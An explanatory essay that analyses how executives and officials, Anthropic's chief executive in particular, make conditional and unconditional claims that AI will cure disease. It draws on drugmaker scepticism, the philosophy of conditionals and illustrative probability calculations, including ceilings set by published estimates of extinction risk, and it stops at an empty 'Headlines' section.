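# Conditional and unconditional claims about AI's benefits in public argument

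## Promises about AI and the conditions attached to them

Company executives, investors and government officials have for several years promised that artificial intelligence (AI) will cure major diseases, speed up economic growth and lift people out of poverty. Some say flatly that these things will happen. Others say that they will or may happen if some condition is met, such as developers keeping the technology safe or the systems continuing to get more capable at the present rate. The same person often makes both kinds of promise, and listeners easily confuse them because both can involve the same cures and sometimes the same dates. A listener who believes the unconditional promise expects the cure, while one who believes the conditional promise expects it only if the condition is met, and so has a reason to ask whether it will be.

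### The roadshow and the prospectus

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Its roadshow, the pitch a company makes to investors when it first sells shares to the public, included a 42-minute video that Anthropic released on 10 November. In the video, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", as quoted by the Indian newspaper Financial Express. He also said, "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles".

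The sentence about miracles is a conditional claim, one that says something will or may happen if something else holds. Its condition is "if we do this right". The sentence about diseases is an unconditional claim, a prediction that the speaker states without its condition. It is still hedged with "I think", which is a qualifier, meaning any word or clause that weakens a claim. "Could", "up to" and "if" clauses are qualifiers too, but most qualifiers are not conditions. An investor can learn from "I think" that Amodei is not certain, but not what would have to go right.

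Perhaps a listener should carry the condition over from one sentence to the other. People often leave a condition unsaid because speaker and audience both take it for granted, and Amodei did talk about risk elsewhere in the video. According to Financial Express, he said that the company that "gets the risks right" would also be the one with the "license to operate". But viewers have to make that link themselves, and many people never had the chance to. An X post that the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* gave only the disease prediction and drew 2.45 million views.

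Anthropic made a weaker claim in the prospectus it had filed on 26 October. The company wrote that AI had the potential to greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", but gave no date. CBS News, in *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, and LBC, in *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests in filing*, both quoted the passage. Its list of diseases includes cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, but not mental illness, which Amodei named in the video.

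"Potentially" again qualifies the claim without setting a condition. Anthropic attached an explicit "if" to its claim about harm instead, saying that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". The Los Angeles Times quoted that line in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), along with a disclaimer about benefits: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", which is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Readers have to combine these passages themselves to get something close to "if we do this right", and the result has no deadline.

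The prospectus also covers at length what could go wrong. The Associated Press, in a report that Boston 25 News ran as *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or about 28 per cent. The rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June, had used 38 pages out of more than 250. Page count is a poor measure of candour. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The newsletter writer thezvi, who read the document closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. The contrast with the video is between a bold forecast and a cautious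 one, partly because companies are legally accountable for what they file.

### Romer's two kinds of optimism

The economist Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize for his work on how economies generate new technology, drew a distinction that applies here. He made it in a 2016 blog post, which he republished after the prize as *Conditional Optimism*. A conference paper on natural resources by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff prompted the post. Over two centuries, annual extraction has grown by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, yet prices show no long-run tendency to rise. Someone in the audience asked how such an optimistic finding could be reconciled with the risk of climate change.

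Romer distinguished complacent optimism, which a child feels while waiting for presents, from conditional optimism, which a child feels while planning a treehouse. The child planning the treehouse thinks that with some wood and nails, and some other kids to help, "we can end up with something really cool".

Romer argued that the theory of growth supports only conditional optimism. Progress isn't free, though it has cost so little relative to its benefits that it seems to be. It depends on what people do, and they can put their ingenuity into the wrong things. As long as nobody pays for emitting greenhouse gases, innovators who find cheaper ways to extract fossil fuel make the world worse off. Romer therefore stated his condition and his conclusion separately. The condition is that "we" adopt policies that start modestly, grow over time and steer innovation away from harmful discoveries and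 towards beneficial ones. His example is a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and then rises slowly but with certainty. The conclusion is that people can then end extreme poverty, raise living standards for everyone and start to reduce the harm they do to nature.

Amodei's condition, "if we do this right," is vaguer than Romer's. Romer named a policy and the country he thought should take the lead, the United States, so anyone can check later whether it happened. Amodei's phrase doesn't specify who "we" are or what counts as right, so if the cures fail to arrive, someone can always reply that the condition wasn't met.

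Romer's distinction concerns attitudes, though, and a speaker's attitude may not match the grammar of the sentence. The sentence about relics of the past has no "if", but Amodei runs a company that is working on the problem, which is not much like waiting for presents. It works as complacent optimism for the people who hear it, since it gives them nothing to do but wait. Romer thought that conditional optimism would also move people to act, while pessimism breeds denial and apathy. He illustrated this with the Club of Rome's mistaken warnings in the 1970s that fossil fuel was running out, but he offered it as a judgement and did not claim to have tested it.

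### The promises from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay titled *Why AI Will Save the World*. The title is an unconditional claim, though titles seldom include conditions.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that powerful AI could raise the rate of biological discovery at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress might fit into five to ten. IBTimes UK, in *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, stressed that he was describing highly capable future systems and was not saying that today's AI would produce cures within a fixed number of years. His claim therefore depends on AI's capability, but only the word "powerful" states that condition, and a reader can easily miss it. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, wrote that Amodei expects to meet the condition through recursive self-improvement,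 in which each model trains a better one until a model is capable enough to solve the problem. Amodei has also conceded that cancer is especially hard to eradicate completely, because the name covers many diseases and they adapt. Guzmán, in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*, presented that concession alongside the roadshow forecast.

In the same year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*. The Conversation quoted him as expecting superintelligence in perhaps a "few thousand days", along with "astounding triumphs" such as a repaired climate, a colony in space and a complete knowledge of physics. None of those predictions contains a condition. Altman also acknowledged that "there are still a lot of details we have to figure out", but that remark doesn't make the triumphs depend on how the remaining work turns out.

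A year later, Altman did use an "if". "If AI stays on the trajectory that we think it will", he wrote in September 2025, "amazing things will be possible". He added, "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". (Ten gigawatts is the electric power the data centres would draw.) Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes both sentences. Altman opens with his conditions, which are that progress continues and that someone supplies the computing power, and neither concerns safety. Meeting them requires building more, whereas meeting Amodei's "if we do this right" requires managing the risks, which might well mean building more slowly. A listener who accepted both men's conditional claims about AI and medicine could still draw opposite lessons from them.

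Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI can be used to "cure all disease", as quoted by Demsas. Financial Express reported that he spoke of a possible "end of disease" within the next decade and of cutting drug discovery from ten years to a few weeks. These excerpts contain no condition, but they are too short to show whether he stated one elsewhere in the interview. He also seems to mean something narrower than the quotations suggest. On Demsas's reading, when Hassabis talks about curing cancer, he means tools such as AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting protein structures, which help researchers develop treatments bit by bit.

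A promise to cure cancer if some condition is met leaves open both whether the condition will be met and what "curing cancer" means. Demsas asked whether it should mean that the disease can never return, or that survivors do as well after five years as people who never had it. Epidemiologists use a test of the second kind. By that standard, earlier detection would already be a large advance, because nearly all patients whose breast cancer is still localised survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread.

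Members of the American cabinet have also made the promise, and Demsas had collected several examples by June 2026. Doug Burgum, the Interior Secretary, listed "curing cancer" among the "wonderful things that can come from AI". On another occasion he dropped the "can" and said that AI is "not only gonna cure cancer, but it's gonna eliminate all kinds of drudgery", with no condition, qualifier or date. Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, said more cautiously that AI could help to turn "most cancers", many of them death sentences today, "into manageable conditions". Wright gave no condition either, but "could help", "most" and "manageable" make his claim more modest, and many oncologists might agree with it.

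Amodei's statements from the summer and autumn of 2026 show how much one person's wording can vary. In July he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress per year, as IBTimes UK reported. In August he replied on X to people who thought his public messages were too negative, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. He wrote that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". The claim is bold, but "possible to cure" is weaker than "cured", since a cure can be possible before anyone has tested it, made it or paid for it. Also in August he called the line that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and said that most people find it deceptive. He thought that "actually curing cancer" would work instead.

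The roadshow video came out three months later, and Kalinic quickly compared the two in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. On 13 November, three days after the video, Amodei told investors at JPMorgan's headquarters, "We want to underpromise and overdeliver". Ghaffary and Forgash (2026) reported the remark in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*.

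On 19 November, when the shares began to trade, Amodei put it differently again. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports him saying that sufficiently powerful AI, working together with humans, "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". He cautioned that the results so far were early and that clinical trials still take time. This version is about the pace of research. It depends on AI being "sufficiently powerful" and gives no date for ending any disease.

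Amodei's softer wording on 19 November repeated the idea of a century of progress in a decade from the 2024 essay. He may have chosen it that day because drug executives had attacked the video in the meantime. That would make it a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker advances a bold claim and defends only a modest one when challenged, but the dates don't establish that.

Some speakers and texts at the same company attach conditions more consistently. Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives* quotes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying at the listing, "If we get this right, we will spend less time on screens", and reports that she also spoke of considerable dangers. Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments*, its page about its charitable and public-interest work, lists aims such as teaching every child to read, then adds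 that "these outcomes are not guaranteed". The company also accepts a responsibility there to see that the advantages of AI are "broadly shared". Sharing is a separate condition from safety and capability, and speakers mention it less often than either.

### Why drugmakers doubt the dates

Most of the drug-company executives who have commented do not expect the major diseases to disappear within ten years, even if developers handle the risks of AI well and no accident or misuse interrupts the work. Their reasons have little to do with AI safety.

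Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, responded to the roadshow claim on X: "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely". Kalinic reported his two reasons, that most of biology is still unmapped and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that trials in people take up most of the time. In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered, he compared human understanding of biology to a toddler's grasp of language. He said that most large language models perform poorly on biology because it follows rules less consistently than human language does. He expects more from narrow models that specialists train on biological data.

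Vas Narasimhan is chief executive of Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. *Drug giant's CEO cools the enthusiasm* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, reports him as saying that AI will not cure cancer within a decade and that people understand only about 5 per cent of what goes on in the human body. But he also estimated, according to MedCity News, that platforms such as Anthropic's Claude Science could cut the time to approval of a drug candidate from roughly 12 years to seven or eight, and might double the industry's success rate from around 8 per cent to 16. He added that AI has mostly not solved the problem of determining whether a given biological target is the right one for a drug.

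His figures allow a rough check on "less than a decade". A drug project that began in late 2026 and moved at his faster pace would reach approval in 2033 or 2034, which is inside Amodei's limit. But that covers only one round of attempts, and at a success rate of 16 per cent about five in six would fail. OpenAI, in a separate paper, put the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. At that pace a treatment would have to enter trials by about the spring of 2029 to finish them by November 2036, which leaves little time to spare. For Alzheimer's or mental illness, researchers would first have to work out what a treatment should target.

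Other executives were blunter. Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca called talk of AI curing cancer "a little bit of a jump". Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, recalled a claim by a tech leader he did not name that AI would cure 90 per cent of human disease in seven years, and said "That's complete BS". Several outlets have set his remark against Amodei's forecast, which was a different claim. Leiden also said that Vertex had asked roughly 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 drug compounds, and that none of them came up with a working drug. Alex Devereson, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told the *Journal* that about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of drug development come from unintended effects in the body, which are hard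 to predict with current AI models. The American regulator has not yet approved a drug designed by AI.

Vertex's experience and the lack of an approved drug are evidence about the AI of the past few years. Amodei could accept both points and keep his forecast, because it is about considerably more capable systems. The objection about trials is harder to answer, because however quickly an AI system proposes a molecule, somebody still has to give it to patients and wait. His date therefore also depends on trials becoming much shorter or far fewer treatments failing in them, a condition he doesn't mention in either of the quoted sentences from the roadshow.

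The drugmakers also have an interest in presenting biology and human trials, their own trade, as the part that nobody can skip. But they are buying the technology too. Lilly gives its staff access to Claude, as CBS News noted, and AstraZeneca has agreed to pay the AI drug developer Insitro 40 million dollars up front and possibly about 1.46 billion more. Narasimhan's doubt is more credible than Leiden's scorn because, as a director of Anthropic, he had some reason to keep quiet.

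A disease can persist even after a cure is approved. Business Today recounted that Amodei's father died of hepatitis C a few years before companies released antiviral drugs that now cure around 95 per cent of the patients who take them. But Demsas cited reports that two-thirds of people with hepatitis C still do not get proper treatment.

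## What the condition changes in meaning and probability

"AI could cure disease", "AI will cure disease" and "if AI is built safely, it will cure disease" are different claims, and different events would show each to be false.

"Could" makes the weakest claim, that some possible course of events leads to the cure. A decade without a cure would not refute it, because something can be possible and never happen. A critic would have to show that the cure is impossible. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly said only that the cures Amodei forecast were "not likely", which is consistent with the claim that they could happen.

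"AI will cure disease" is false if the cure doesn't come. But without a date, the claim's defenders can always ask for more time. The roadshow sentence about "relics of the past" includes a date, so anyone can check it in November 2036.

The word "will" does not express certainty, even if it is a modal like "would", "might" and "must", as Cariani argues in *The Modal Future*. On his view, "the water will boil" works much like "the water would have boiled if you had turned on the stove". Cariani imagines that he is about to flip a fair coin, and he gives "it will land heads" about 50 per cent credence. If "will" meant "in every possible future", he should give the sentence no credence, because the coin lands tails in some possible future. Santorio and Cariani, in *Will done Better*, propose that "will" selects a single future, and that the sentence is true if the coin lands heads in that one.

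Negation also distinguishes "will" from "might". Denying that AI will cure cancer just means saying that it won't, but denying that AI might cure cancer means saying that it can't, which is much stronger than saying that it might not. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Cariani's *The Modal Future* explains how such contrasts led him to treat "will" differently from other modals.

Kissine (2008) argues the opposite in *Why will is not a modal*. The dispute hardly matters for dated predictions, because on either view "Mary will come" is false if she stays at home. But Kissine also lists a general use of "will", as in "oil will float on water". A listener could take "AI will cure disease" the same way, as a description of what AI is able to do, which would make it close to "AI could cure disease".

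A speaker can say "AI will cure most diseases by 2036" when only fairly confident of it. It is an old puzzle whether the sentence is already true or false in 2026. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, some logicians hold that no such prediction is true beforehand, because the future is open, and others find that unacceptable. In practice, a listener can only judge how good the speaker's reasons are.

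### What "if" adds

Philosophers agree that "if AI is built safely, it will cure disease" is false if developers build AI safely and it does not cure disease. They disagree about how to assess the claim if developers don't build it safely. Dorothy Edgington's *Indicative Conditionals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised 2025) compares three kinds of theory.

On the truth-functional theory, which logic textbooks teach, a conditional is true unless its condition holds and its conclusion fails. If nobody builds AI safely, the promise "if AI is built safely, it will cure diseases" is therefore automatically true, and so is "if AI is built safely, it will cure nothing". Edgington illustrates the oddity with a road forecast. Suppose the chance of snow is 0.5, and the chance that the road will be impassable if it snows is 0.2. On this theory, "if it snows, the road will be impassable"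 has a probability of 0.6, which rises to 0.8 when the chance of snow drops to 0.25. In the same way, the less a listener trusted developers to build AI safely, the more probable the promise of cures would become.

Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that we judge a conditional by the possible situation that meets its condition and otherwise differs least from the actual one. On this account, "If AI is built safely, it will cure disease" is true if AI cures disease in that situation. The promise is therefore true or false even if developers fail to build AI safely, though it is hard to see how anyone would check it.

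Edgington favours the suppositional theory, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. On this theory, people judge a conditional by supposing that its condition holds and asking how likely the conclusion then is. If the condition turns out to be false, she writes, "there is no proposition that I asserted". *A Theory of Conditional Assertion* (2019) quotes an older, stronger version, on which the affirmation is then "as if it had never been made". The philosopher W. V. Quine considered this the everyday attitude, although the paper concedes that it is not among the dominant theories now. But Edgington thinks that the speaker has still expressed a conditional belief. An investor who bought shares because of that belief can still ask whether the speaker had good grounds for it.

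Bruno de Finetti turned the idea into a scheme with three truth values in 1936. A conditional is true if the condition and conclusion both hold, false if only the condition holds, and undefined if the condition fails. The last column below uses his scheme.

| What happens by 2036 | "AI could cure disease" | "AI will cure disease by 2036" | "If AI is built safely, it will cure disease by 2036" |
|---|---|---|---|
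| Safe AI, cure | true | true | true |
| Safe AI, no cure | not refuted | false | false |
| Unsafe AI, cure | true | true | undefined |
| Unsafe AI, no cure | not refuted | false | undefined |

By adding the "if", a speaker avoids being wrong in the bottom row, where developers fail at safety and no cure arrives.

A critic can reject the conditional claim without accepting its condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, someone can deny that "if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven" without being committed to God's existence. Most of the drug executives were rejecting the conditional claim, since safe AI would not have removed their doubts. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe might accept the conditional claim and still think that the cures will never come. Both the executives and the person who expects catastrophe would deny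 the unconditional claim that AI will cure disease by 2036.

A sentence with no "if" can also take on a condition from an earlier sentence. Cariani and Santorio, in *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, discuss an observation by the linguist Peter Klecha. Someone says, "If the supplies arrive tomorrow, it will be late in the day", then says what the supplies "will contain". The second sentence is only about the case in which the supplies arrive. Likewise, a speaker who said "If we do this right, we will see an age of miracles. Cancer will disappear" would have made two conditional claims. If an editor cut the first sentence, the second would become an unconditional claim even though its wording stayed the same.

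### How much difference the condition makes

Let B stand for the benefit, say a cure, and S for "developers build AI safely". Then

P(B) = P(B|S)P(S) + P(B|not S)P(not S)

where P(B|S) is the probability of B supposing that S holds. The formula adds up the two ways in which the benefit can arrive, with safe AI and without it. Each product uses a rule that Edgington takes from Thomas Bayes (1763): to find the chance that two things will both happen, take the chance of the first and multiply it by the chance of the second if the first does happen. In her example, a student is 50 per cent sure that the test will be on conditionals and 80 per cent sure of passing if it is, and so should be 40 per cent sure that both will happen.

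Here are some illustrative numbers, which are nobody's estimates. Suppose that the chance of safe AI is 0.8, that the chance of a cure is 0.5 if AI is safe, and that it is 0.05 if AI is unsafe. Then

P(B) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.41

On the suppositional theory, the right degree of confidence in "if AI is built safely, it will cure disease" is 0.5. For "AI will cure disease" it is 0.41. The gap of 0.09 isn't large, and a little algebra shows where it comes from:

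P(B|S) − P(B) = P(not S) × [P(B|S) − P(B|not S)]

With the numbers above, the gap is 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.09. Leaving out the condition hardly changes the probability if safe AI is nearly certain, or if the cure is about as likely to come without it. But a listener who puts the chance of safe AI at 0.3 would give the unconditional claim a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.185, which is less than half the speaker's. The two still agree about the conditional claim, because both put P(B|S) at 0.5.

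The gap can be negative when the claim has a deadline. Suppose safety work takes time, so the chance of a cure by 2036 is 0.3 with safe AI and 0.4 with a reckless rush. If the chance of safe AI is still 0.8, the unconditional probability is 0.32, slightly higher than the conditional probability of 0.3. Adding "if it is built safely" would then make the dated forecast less likely, although it might make the same forecast without a date more likely.

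It also matters which condition the speaker chose. In his September 2025 statement, Altman's condition was that AI stays on its expected trajectory. Even if AI will cure disease if it becomes capable enough, it doesn't follow that it will do so if it becomes capable enough and nobody makes it safe. Edgington gives the example of a match, which will probably light if you strike it but probably won't if you dip it in water first.

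### A chain of conditions

Safety is only one of the things that have to go well. A fuller version of the promise might have four steps, again with illustrative numbers that are separate from the ones above:

- Developers build AI safely: 0.8.
- The AI is capable enough to find the treatments, given that it is safe: 0.7.
- Researchers complete the trials in time, given both of those: 0.5.
- Patients everywhere can get the treatments, given all of that: 0.5.

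The product falls to 0.56 after the second step, 0.28 after the third and 0.14 after the fourth. Each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail, but the chance that all four succeed is about one in seven.

Each probability must be estimated as if the earlier steps have already happened, which is easy to get wrong. Kalinic repeats an X user's claim that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years from the first test in humans to approval. The source is weak, but if the figure is right and nothing changes, a drug that entered human testing in November 2026 would reach patients around 2040, and 0.5 for the trial step looks generous. However, this step assumes that AI can already find treatments for the major diseases. An AI that capable might also predict which drugs will fail or help design shorter trials, and the past average comes from trials run without one.

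A speaker also can't always chain conditionals together. If every developer stops work tomorrow, AI will do no great harm. We can grant that if AI does no great harm, it will cure disease. But it doesn't follow that if every developer stops work tomorrow, AI will cure disease. Someone who accepts the second conditional is thinking of worlds in which developers keep building and manage the risks. So the probability of "capable enough" depends on how AI became safe, and a method that made AI safe by keeping it weak would lower that probability.

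A chain like this can also make a benefit look less likely than it is, because it counts only one route and there may be others. The narrow biological models that Ricks prefers, for instance, might lead to some cures even if general AI disappoints. A critic can also make the benefit look less likely by dividing the route into smaller steps without raising the probability of each. Four steps at 0.9 each give 0.66, while ten give 0.35. If the ten steps are only parts of the original four, their probabilities should be higher, so that they still multiply to 0.66.

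### Why ending poverty depends on sharing

Researchers can discover a cure that many patients never get, as happened with hepatitis C. A promise only that AI will help to discover and test cures in time therefore depends on just the first three steps, and its probability is 0.28.

The claim that poverty has ended means that nobody, or almost nobody, has to live on less than some minimum, so it is partly a claim about distribution.

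In an imaginary country of 100 people, the poverty line is 3 dollars a day. Ninety people live on 50 dollars a day and ten live on 2. If AI doubles the country's total income and all of the extra money goes to the ninety, the same ten people are still poor. Even without AI, the country could have raised them to the poverty line with 10 dollars a day in total, about 0.2 per cent of its original income. In a country where even the average income is below the line, sharing alone would not be enough, and growth from AI could make a real difference. But there too, poverty would end only if the growth reached the poor.

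Some promises about disease also depend on distribution. A disease is not a relic of the past while millions of people still have it. The truth of Amodei's roadshow sentence therefore depends on the fourth step as well as the third. With the illustrative numbers, its probability is 0.14, half that of the promise about discovery.

### A ceiling from the speaker's own risk estimate

Some people who expect great benefits from AI also think that it might kill everyone, and the two probabilities limit each other. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that would prevent the benefit. The benefit can then arrive only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so

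P(B) = P(B|no catastrophe) × (1 − p)

If a catastrophe would prevent the benefit, the probability of the benefit can't be more than 1 minus the probability of catastrophe. A speaker who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the unconditional probability of the benefit at 90 per cent has contradicted herself, provided that both figures cover the same period.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, whom *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes as Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote on X that "we" earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported the remark on 9 September, after one of Hubinger's colleagues had resigned over similar fears. Hubinger therefore can't consistently assign a probability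 above 90 per cent to any benefit that requires people to be alive when the decade ends. But he gave the figure as his personal estimate, not Anthropic's, so it can't be used to show that Amodei contradicted himself.

Amodei declined to give a percentage when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for one on 12 September. He said he used to use "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to express that there was some chance of things going wrong, but not a very high one. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he now finds it more illuminating to ask which paths lead to good and bad outcomes. He said a 10 per cent chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". The chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right paths, he said, and "could be even higher than that" on the wrong ones.

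The same probability formula applies here, with catastrophe in place of benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 2 per cent on the right path and 40 per cent on the wrong one. If the right path has a chance of 0.8, the overall risk is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or just under 10 per cent. If it has a chance of 0.5, the overall risk is 21 per cent. Amodei's answer is useful to people who can choose the path, because they need to know how much the choice matters. But most viewers can't choose it, and he didn't indicate how likely the right path is. Two months later, in the roadshow, he predicted the end of several diseases unconditionally, which he had avoided doing when talking about harm.

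Other published estimates give different ceilings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, had earlier estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would end humanity within 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* (September 2026). This gives a ceiling of 80 to 90 per cent for a benefit that has to exist after 30 years. The ceiling can't be used to test a forecast about the next ten years, because a catastrophe in 2050 would not prevent a cure for Alzheimer's in 2035.

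In October *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, summarised video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research had recorded with current and former staff of AI companies. Neel Nanda, an employee of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Irving's estimate sets a ceiling of about half on the chance that humans survive and benefit, so he could not consistently think that outcome more likely than not. These too are personal views, and Palisade admits that its interviewees are unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

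The research group AI Impacts ran a wider survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Across 1,489 answers, the mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 18 per cent and the median was 10. SMARTmania notes that only about a tenth of the people approached took part. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 per cent and a quarter at or above 25. The ceiling on the chance of the benefit is higher here, because people who had lost control of their future might still have had their diseases cured. If p is the chance of the catastrophe and q is the chance of the benefit given the catastrophe, the ceiling rises from 1 − p to 1 − p + pq. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.5, it is 95 per cent instead of 90.

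Shendruk objects that percentages like these aren't backed by data, which is a good reason not to treat them as measurements. The ceiling still applies, because it is only a check on whether a speaker's opinions are consistent with each other, not on whether they are true.

A bigger weakness is that the ceiling is usually too high to show that anyone's claims are inconsistent. Someone who sees a 10 per cent risk can still be 85 per cent confident of a cure. Treating 1 − p as the chance of the benefit would also be a mistake because, as a reader who commented on Hanania's article pointed out, much of the remaining probability belongs to worlds in which AI never becomes superhuman and "not much changes". If p is 0.1, the chance of such an outcome is 0.3, and neither outcome would bring the cure, the ceiling drops from 0.9 to 0.6.

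Risk estimates can also depend on unstated conditions. Another comment on the article suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict AI. Their low risk estimates would then depend on that regulation, so nobody could use them to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

### When "right" only means that it worked

"If we do this right" can be an empty condition. If "right" means "in such a way that the benefits arrive", the claim is only that the benefits will arrive if they arrive. P(B|S) is then 1 by definition, P(B) is the same as P(S), and the speaker has said nothing about how likely either is.

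One way to test whether the condition is empty is to describe a world in which developers did everything right and the cure still didn't come. This is easy if "right" means "without accidents or misuse", because the drugmakers have already described a world where AI is safe and the trials are still running in 2036. But if the speaker would say that developers can't have done everything right in that world, because the cure didn't come, then the condition is empty.

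Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, comes close to this. He describes his 2024 essay on AI's benefits as the dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed" and AI "was applied with skill and compassion to raise the quality of life for everyone". Addressing the risks is a real condition, because people could do it without getting any cures, but the rest of the description already includes a good part of the benefit. However, "to raise" may describe only a purpose, which people could pursue with skill and compassion and still fail to achieve. Amodei also says that he wrote the earlier essay to give people "something inspiring to fight for". A dream doesn't have to pass the test for a forecast, but it becomes a problem when someone treats it as one.

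His remark to CNN about the right paths has a similar problem, since it isn't obvious what makes a path right except a low chance of disaster. But according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he went on to say that the way to take the right paths is for the industry, and to some extent the world, to work together. He also warned that if developers go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge", which would make the risk very high. And he proposed embedded evaluators, independent observers who would work inside AI companies much as supervisors do in some banks. Outsiders could check whether the evaluators are in place long before anyone knows how AI turns out. The claim could also turn out false, since something might still go badly wrong even if companies cooperate and admit the evaluators.

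### Conditions that the speaker controls

The head of an AI company has a good deal of influence over whether his company builds AI safely, whereas an astronomer who says "if the sky is clear, we will see the comet" has no influence over the clouds. When Anthropic's shares began to trade, Amodei argued that avoiding the hazards depends entirely on deliberate choices by developers, as Business Today reported, and said that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". Anthropic is one of those developers, so when he says "if we do this right", he is talking partly about what he himself intends to do.

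His "if" statement may therefore be a forecast, a promise or a warning. As a forecast, it is a claim anyone could make about how likely the cures are if AI is safe.

Listeners may well hear the conditional claim as a promise that the company will build AI safely and deliver the cures. Edgington points out that people don't break a conditional promise when its condition fails. Someone who promises to see a doctor if the pain gets worse can stay at home if it gets better. But she also imagines that Fred asks his head of department to see to it that he gives the Kant lectures if his appointment is extended. The head agrees, then does all she can to prevent the extension. On the truth-functional theory she has done what he asked, which Edgington finds implausible. A developer who neglected safety and then explained that the cures were only ever promised for safe AI would be in much the same position.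 The promise would have lapsed through the developer's own neglect, and that bears on what the developer owes the people who relied on it.

A warning gives the hearer a reason to keep the condition from coming true. "If you press that switch, there will be an explosion" is useful to someone standing next to the switch. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could pose catastrophic risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly", but most people who read a prospectus don't develop AI, so the sentence works better as a warning to rival companies and governments, or to Anthropic's own staff.

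Amodei and Irving disagree about how much of the condition one company controls. Amodei told CNN that Anthropic can't secure the right path alone. Irving told Reuters, according to SMARTmania, that AI companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. If Amodei is right, his "if" is largely a forecast about what other people will do, but if Irving is right, it is much closer to a promise.

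Talking about the condition may also change how likely it is. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", presumably because people who hold it stop trying to prevent the disaster. Unconditional promises of cures could similarly lead people to care less about safety. If that lowered the chance of safe AI from 0.8 to 0.6, the chance of a cure in the first example would fall from 0.41 to 0.32. This is a conjecture about how audiences react, and many people might instead become more determined to protect a future they had been promised.

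## How the condition is lost on the way to the audience

Most people hear promises about AI through headlines, news reports and summaries, and the condition can drop out each time somebody passes the claim on. It can also be lost when a reader skims past the "if", or remembers the promised benefit but forgets what it depended on. Researchers have measured such losses at each stage, but mostly for other qualifiers, such as "might" and "up to", and seldom for conditions.

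### Headlines

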